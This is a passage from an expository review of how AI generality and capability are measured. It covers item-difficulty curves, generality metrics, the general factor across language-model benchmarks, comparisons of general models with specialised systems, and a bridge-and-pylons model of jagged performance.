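Under the new formula, the specialist appears more general than the large model, and a system that solves everything appears the least general. A perfect step gets a larger spread the further right it ends, so the formula penalises capability. This is surely unintended, since Dhar and colleagues want a small spread to indicate reliable success before a clean decline. The original formula fits their argument better.

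### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues tried the metric on letter series, a type of intelligence test that dates from the 1930s. The test taker continues a series or fills in a missing letter. In an easy series such as *a, d, g, j*, each letter is three places after the one before. They used results from 48 people and 12 programs. They set the difficulty of each item without looking at those results, using a measure from computer science that combines the length of the shortest program that solves the item with the time the program needs to run.

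Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well, with capabilities between 11 and 12. Hernández-Orallo's earlier report gives the average human curve on this kind of test a capability of 9.86 and a spread of 2.57, assuming that people solve everything below difficulty 7 and nothing above 14. Yet the two programs were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series that followed their kind of pattern but failed simple series that followed other patterns.

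Most of the programs that always gave the same letter had low capability and low generality. The exception, which always answered *a*, looked more general only because *a* happened to be the solution to a few easy items. With so few items, a handful of lucky answers can change a system's measured generality considerably. MagicHaskeller, a program that works out rules from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, was about as capable and as general as a typical person.

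The metric can detect that the two step-finding programs failed items most people find easy. An average score would have put them near the top without showing these failures. Both programs were simple and old by current standards, though, so the result isn't evidence about today's language models.

The researchers applied the same method to other tests. In the table, *γ* is the normalised generality, averaged over everyone or everything tested. The last column shows how closely generality correlated with capability.

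| Test | Tested | Average *γ* | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best route through a maze | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques, six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |

About 13% of the people in the maze test had a negative *γ*, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Some may have used a strategy that suited only certain mazes, such as always heading for the nearest target. But each person did only 23 mazes, so chance could also have produced some negative values.

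In the object test, a distorted picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose which of two objects it had shown. People were both the most capable and the most general. People and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on all the easiest pictures, but none of the neural networks were. The correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test covered a small range of difficulties. When a test ends soon after the point where a system starts to fail, a more capable system almost automatically has a steeper curve.

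The rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours to remember. Researchers often summarise such tests by the number of correct choices a rat makes before its first mistake, as if its memory worked perfectly up to a limit and then failed. The rats' curves were nearly flat, so they had no such clear limit. Similarly, saying that an AI system "can handle" tasks up to a certain difficulty is misleading if its curve is flat rather than steep.

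Capability and generality were only weakly related in most of the tests. A system can therefore become more capable without becoming more specialised, but it won't necessarily become more general. A system's capability and generality figures, like its ADeLe ability scores, don't change when other systems are added to the comparison. The results of factor analysis can change, because it looks for patterns across a whole group.

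### The difficulty scale

All of this depends on the numbers the evaluator assigns to difficulty. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report acknowledges that changing the distances between items, for example by using a logarithmic scale, changes the area under the curve even if the items stay in the same order. Changing the distances can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a medium model always succeeds below difficulty 0.5 and succeeds half the time from 0.5 to 2. The second column below replaces each difficulty *h* with log₂(1 + *h*).

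| | Spread on the original scale | Spread on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Medium model | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Large model | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The medium model is more general on the first scale and the large model on the second, even though their answers haven't changed. Normalising doesn't fix this, because *γ* also switches from slightly favouring the medium model to slightly favouring the large one.

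The results are most meaningful when difficulty is measured in equal steps, so that going from 1 to 2 adds as much demand as going from 4 to 5. The number of odours to remember is a natural unit of this sort. Anyone who calculates spread from rubric levels, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, has to assume that the levels are equally far apart.

A test of 419 programs for identifying three species of iris from their petal and sepal measurements shows how much the choice of difficulty measure can matter with real data. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues first defined a flower's difficulty as the share of the ten most similar flowers that belonged to a different species. They then defined it as the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower.

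| | Difficulty from neighbours | Difficulty from decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Average *γ* | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of *γ* with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable program | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general program | A decision tree with probabilities at its ends | A support vector machine |

Both definitions are sensible, but the choice between them changes which program comes first on each measure. It also changes whether more capable programs tend to be less general.

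Pooling domains also assumes that difficulty 2 in grammar is comparable with difficulty 2 in vision. Suppose a system solves everything up to difficulty 2 in all ten domains, but the graders rated the items in five domains one level too high. The system will appear to solve everything up to 2 and half of the items from 2 to 3. Its spread will be 0.5 instead of 0, so it will look uneven only because of the grading error.

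Evaluators can reduce these problems by fixing the difficulty scale before the test and recalculating the results with at least one plausible alternative scale. They also need some items that every system can solve and others that every system fails. If the hardest item has difficulty 5, a system that solves everything gets a spread of zero, regardless of how it would perform at difficulty 6.

### Separating unevenness from chance

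Small tests make systems look more uneven than they are. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving any item in any of ten domains, and each domain has only 20 items. Its domain scores will have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points from chance alone, so scores of 45% in one domain and 75% in another would be unremarkable. This random variation will lower the system's geometric mean and may push its scores in some domains below a threshold.

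*GENSTRAT* (2026), which studies how language models play strategic games, includes a way to correct for this. It describes each game by five features and predicts a model's result on one game from its results on similar games. The differences between predicted and actual results show how much the model's performance jumps between games that ought to be alike. If *v* is the variance of these differences and *e*² the average squared sampling error, the remaining unevenness is

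$$J = \sqrt{\max(0,\; v - e^2)}$$

The method leaves out gradual changes, such as a steady decline as games become more complex, because they can be predicted from results on similar games. In a trial with artificial data that combined a trend with jumps of size 0.14, *J* was 0.15, so the correction worked about as intended. DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model, had a *J* of only 0.05.

A low *J* doesn't mean that a model is good at the games or at many kinds of task. But the correction would be useful for domain scores too. An evaluator should subtract the variation that luck would produce with the same number of items before concluding that one system is less general than another because its scores vary more.

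## What comparisons across many tasks show about generality

The comparisons of toxicity classifiers, grammar checkers and voice assistants each covered one kind of work. To find out whether breadth usually reduces performance, researchers have to compare a general system with many specialised ones, each on its own task.

### ChatGPT against the best system for each task

An early attempt was *ChatGPT* (Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues, 2023), whose subtitle calls the chatbot a jack of all trades and master of none. Kocoń and colleagues gave ChatGPT 25 language tasks, such as recognising spam, sarcasm and emotions, or working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. For each task they found the best specialised system and either ran it themselves or took its published score. If that system scored *s* and ChatGPT scored *c*, ChatGPT's loss was

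$$\text{loss} = 100\% \times \frac{s - c}{s}$$

The best spam filter scored 99.4% and ChatGPT 82.7%, for example, which is a loss of 17%.

| Tasks | Best specialised systems | ChatGPT | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 73.7% | 56.5% | 25.5% |
| 8 emotion tasks | 60.3% | 28.4% | 52.6% |
| 17 other tasks | 80.0% | 69.7% | 12.8% |

ChatGPT was behind on every task, but its average loss depends heavily on how the tasks are counted. Five of the eight emotion tasks use the same collection of comments, GoEmotions, with different amounts of information about the reader. If those five count as one task, the average loss falls from 25.5% to about 18%.

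The 73.7% also averages the scores of 25 different systems, one for each task. The spam filter only filters spam, so it would average 4% if it were given zeros for the other 24 tasks. The study therefore shows that someone with one job to do was better off with the right specialised system in early 2023, but not that any of those systems was better than ChatGPT overall.

Kocoń and colleagues also found larger losses on harder tasks, with a correlation of 0.46. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because they defined difficulty as 100% minus the best specialised score and measured loss as a percentage of that same score. A ten-point gap is a loss of 11% if the specialised system scores 90, but 20% if it scores 50.

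GPT-4, tested on five of the tasks, came within 1% to 6% of the best systems on two tests of drawing inferences from sentences. On two emotion tasks it was about 50% behind them and did worse than the older ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's gap with the best systems was due to the prompt, since a different wording raised its score on one emotion task by 14.8 points.

### Where specialised systems still lead

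In translation, a general model has since overtaken the specialised systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition that compared 36 submitted systems with 24 language models and online services added by the organisers. To make the test harder, the organisers used a program that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, and kept the most difficult news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts. Professional annotators marked the errors in the translations. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and came first in 14 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group in only six of 15 pairs.

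Automatic metrics would have given the opposite result, because they ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a dedicated translation system, first in all but one language pair. The annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Most competitors also used language models in their entries, usually by fine-tuning them, so the contest wasn't purely between specialists and generalists.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) found a similar order among the 2026 systems, with GPT-5.5 and other strong general systems near the top and small open models near the bottom. This evidence is weaker because the judge was a language model and there were no human ratings to check it against.

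Small general models often translate worse than dedicated systems. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) tested models that people can run on their own computers. On chrF++, a metric that counts the character and word sequences a translation shares with a reference, the best local model trailed the best dedicated system in every target language. The gap averaged 2.6 points for Romance languages and 7.3 for Germanic ones. On COMET, a metric trained on human judgements, the difference was not significant for French or German, but the local models still trailed in Danish and Swedish.

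The outcomes in translation, grammar and toxicity differ, even with strong general models:

| Field | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2025 competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro and dedicated systems, rated by professional annotators | General model ahead |
| Grammar, BEA-2019 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with an optimised prompt and the best fine-tuned corrector | 78.3 to 78.7, too close to call |
| Toxicity, Civil Comments | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Detoxify, flagging the same share of comments | Detoxify ahead, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.33 |

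A plausible explanation is that specialised systems keep their lead where the right answer depends on local convention. The annotators in the translation contest judged whether a text was a good translation, which a model can learn from general text. In the toxicity test, the right answer was whatever a particular group of crowd workers had said, which favours a system trained on similar labels. The emotion tasks of 2023 were similar. Grammar tests are in between because they reward one expert's style of correction, much of which a long prompt can describe. Three fields are too few to establish this, and results may vary even within one field. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a dedicated translation model, warns that a system can translate well in one domain and badly in another, even in the same language.

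Whether breadth reduces performance also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o for grammar raised its score by 20 points, a large gain from specialising the same model. But buyers can also choose a different model, and a much larger general one can make up for its lack of specialisation, as Gemini did in translation.

### The general factor

When researchers give many language models the same set of tests, the models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people in 1904, and psychologists call it the positive manifold. He explained it by a general factor, *g*, which influences the results of every test. In its simplest form, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

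$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + u_{ij}$$

where *g*ᵢ is the model's general factor, *λ*ⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and *u*ᵢⱼ is everything else, including luck.

A simple way to see how much the tests have in common is to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, its share of the variance is

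$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives 81%, and the actual figure was 79.4%.

Other studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger group of models, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used a very small one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of benchmarks, including computer games and tasks with images, and estimates missing scores from those of similar models.

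| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different tests and somewhat different methods. Zhu's 96 "models" also include the same model at several reasoning settings, which have similar profiles.

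Some pairs of tests are barely correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between a programming test and a hard knowledge test was only 0.04. The number of factors found also depends on the rule for deciding when to stop looking for more. Zhu's review of earlier work cites a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and others that found three factors in 27 tasks, and one by Maimon and colleagues that found eight in 44 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the largest factor in the three-factor study was comprehension, which correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

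The research group Epoch AI uses the pattern to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score follows the same S-shaped curve as in ADeLe. The method finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. It can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between index values are meaningful. Unlike ADeLe, the index estimates difficulty from the models' results, so new results can slightly change an old model's value.

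A single number summarises a model's performance across benchmarks fairly well because the benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

### Why the factor doesn't measure a system's breadth

A correlation describes how models differ from one another, so it can't show how many tasks any one of them does well. In the invented scores below, models A to D form one population and E to H another. The standard is 65 on every task.

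| Model | Mathematics | Editing | Images | Tasks at the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 5 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 40 | 75 | 10 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 20 | 1 of 3 |
| E | 92 | 92 | 92 | 3 of 3 |
| F | 92 | 88 | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| G | 88 | 92 | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| H | 88 | 88 | 92 | 3 of 3 |

Among models A to D, scores on the three tests correlate perfectly and one factor accounts for all the variance, yet every model is good only at editing. Models E to H all reach the standard on all three tasks, but their scores are uncorrelated and there is no general factor.

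This kind of analysis can't include single-task tools, because one score isn't enough to tell whether a system's results rise together. Perspective, for example, has a score for toxicity but none for mathematics or translation. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index value, and warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

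Entering zeros for the missing tests would make the general factor disappear. Suppose a population has 12 tools, each scoring 100 on a different one of 12 tests and zero on the rest. The correlation between any two tests is then −1/11, or about −0.09. If researchers mixed such tools with language models, the strength of the general factor would depend on how many tools they included. The factor found in language models therefore partly results from studying only systems meant to do everything.

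Release date also accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor in Zhu's data (*R*² = 0.505). When Zhu separated the scores into three factors, the largest held 74.5% of the variance that the tests shared. Adjusting every test for release date lowered this share to 59.6%, but with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 percentage points. A leaderboard that compares models released a year apart may largely show which are newer.

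### Whether the best systems are also the most general

A program can win a competition with many tasks by excelling at some of them, without improving on the rest. Hernández-Orallo investigated whether this happens in practice. He started from another of Spearman's findings, that the correlation between tests was weaker in more able people. It was 0.47 in a group of normal ability and 0.78 in a group of low ability. If AI systems followed the same pattern, the best ones would owe more of their success to separate, specialised skills.

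He examined the results of a 2015 competition in which programs had to play many different video games. He then ran a second experiment with simple programs acting in small artificial worlds, where he could generate many tasks and programs automatically. The correlations didn't weaken among the more able programs in either case, but the data didn't clearly show that they strengthened. The results therefore gave no sign that progress was coming from specialisation, but they also didn't prove that the winners were the most general.

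Such comparisons can mislead because correlations shrink when the members of a group are similar. Suppose 80% of the variance in each test comes from a general ability and 20% from other causes, so that any two tests correlate at 0.8. In a group of strong systems with only half as much variance in general ability, the correlation falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67, although the tests depend on that ability in the same way. The choice of tests also affects the correlations. Hernández-Orallo cites an experiment on people in which Spearman's effect vanished when the more able group got harder problems.

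The competition is more than ten years old, and its programs were very different from current language models. Its organisers also designed it to reward generality. Repeating it with today's models would be useful, but it would still compare groups of systems and couldn't show whether a particular winner was general.

### Breadth or an ability to learn

Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators can measure generality without any concept of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of "intelligence": that a system should do well on many tasks (generality), that a fixed list of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that some inner property explains the results (realism). They think evaluation needs only generality, which they define as expected performance over a distribution *Q* of tasks:

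$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here *f*ₘ(*t*) is the performance of model *M* on task *t*, from 0 to 1. They cover reliability by adding their version of spread, which depends on how success changes with difficulty.

They support this with a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports, and it does well at all of them. Another assumes that handball and badminton are the only sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", which turns out not to exist because the sports have incompatible demands. This isn't a convincing argument against realism, because they assume that the third engineer fails. A robot with good balance and quick reactions might well learn all three sports faster.

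Their evidence from real models is that those with higher scores on ARC-AGI puzzles don't always rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. That is a good reason not to treat puzzle scores as a measure of usefulness. However, Epoch AI found that rankings on different benchmarks mostly agree, so the disagreement may be due more to those two tests than to the nature of intelligence.

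Chollet's definition of intelligence represents the opposing view, that a system is general because it can learn tasks nobody prepared it for. The two views disagree most clearly about a product that bundles a hundred separate classifiers. By Dhar and colleagues' definition, the product is as general as a system can be if *Q* contains only those hundred tasks, but it scores badly on both views if *Q* also contains new ones. Much of the dispute therefore depends on which tasks the evaluator includes, and Dhar and colleagues do say that the sample should be diverse and representative.

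The general factor does not prove that a single ability explains broad success. Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want all of them.

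Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in its second principal component. Models that rank high on this component are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently didn't extend fully to other abilities. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't regard it as strong evidence.

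Zhu's results also suggest that a single number omits some information. A plain average of the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in a held-out test of professional or agentic work, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with simple linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

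Dhar and colleagues' definition is enough to describe what a system can do now, provided the task distribution is clear. It is harder to predict how the system will do on an unfamiliar task. A high average would be good evidence that it will succeed in the deep world, but in the contingent world the evaluator would need to know whether the developer had trained the model on something similar.

### Failures behind a high average

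In either case, a model can have a high average and still fail badly on some tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why users may meet these failures more often than they expect. Gans, an economist, compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model is accurate at each pylon but has to guess between them, and its guesses get worse as the gap widens.

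Suppose a bridge alternates between gaps of 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but somebody walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones. The average gap they experience is

$$(0.2 \times 2) + (0.8 \times 8) = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the simple average. In Gans's full model, the pylons stand at random positions, and the average gap a user experiences is exactly twice the simple average.

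Adding pylons makes the bridge safer but no more even. Doubling their number shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and the average gap users experience to 3.4 metres, but users still spend 80% of their time on the longer gaps. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. Users also benefit from knowing where the gaps are, because they can then rely on the model for the short ones and do the rest without it.

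Gans's model also shows how a specialised tool can beat a general system with an excellent average. In the model, the expected squared error at a random point in a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. Suppose a general system covers 100 metres of tasks with gaps of 1 metre, except for one gap of 8 metres, and a specialised tool covers only those 8 metres, with gaps of 1 metre.

| | General model | Specialised tool |
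|---|---|---|
| Average error over all 100 metres | 0.26 | Can't do 92 of them |
| Average error on the 8 metres | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The general model's overall error is low, but on the specialised tool's job its error is eight times the tool's. If that job is detecting abusive comments in a dialect that the model rarely saw in training, a forum whose members write in that dialect will get much worse results than the model's overall error would lead it to expect.

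Gans assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly over the bridge. Real users probably ask many of the questions that developers prepared for, so their experience would be better than Gans's model predicts. Developers can also look for long gaps and fill them deliberately instead of adding pylons at random. Gans treats this as a separate kind of improvement because it makes the AI's performance more even as well as more accurate.

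A model's results can vary more across tasks simply because its scores are higher. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 versions of language models for as many distinct ideas as they could produce on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models varied more from question to question, with a great many ideas on some and very few on others, but a weak model that never has more than a few ideas can't vary much. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of one agent that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 and another that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second has a higher variance only because all its scores are twice as high. The differences between subjects are more informative. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience.

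Narrow systems can have hidden gaps too. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026), small neural networks learned a single artificial task, which was to predict the probabilities of three categories for the next board from a sequence of earlier boards. The correct probabilities were either ½, ¼ and ¼ or ¼, ¼ and ½, depending on what had happened several boards earlier. The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. Yet on some specially constructed sequences, their predictions were off by about 0.25 in total variation distance, roughly the error a network would make if it confused the two situations completely.

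A specialised tool therefore has an advantage only if its training covered the cases its users will meet. Gans recommends reporting the worst results by group of similar tasks alongside the average. For the general model in the example, that would mean reporting 1.33 as well as 0.26.
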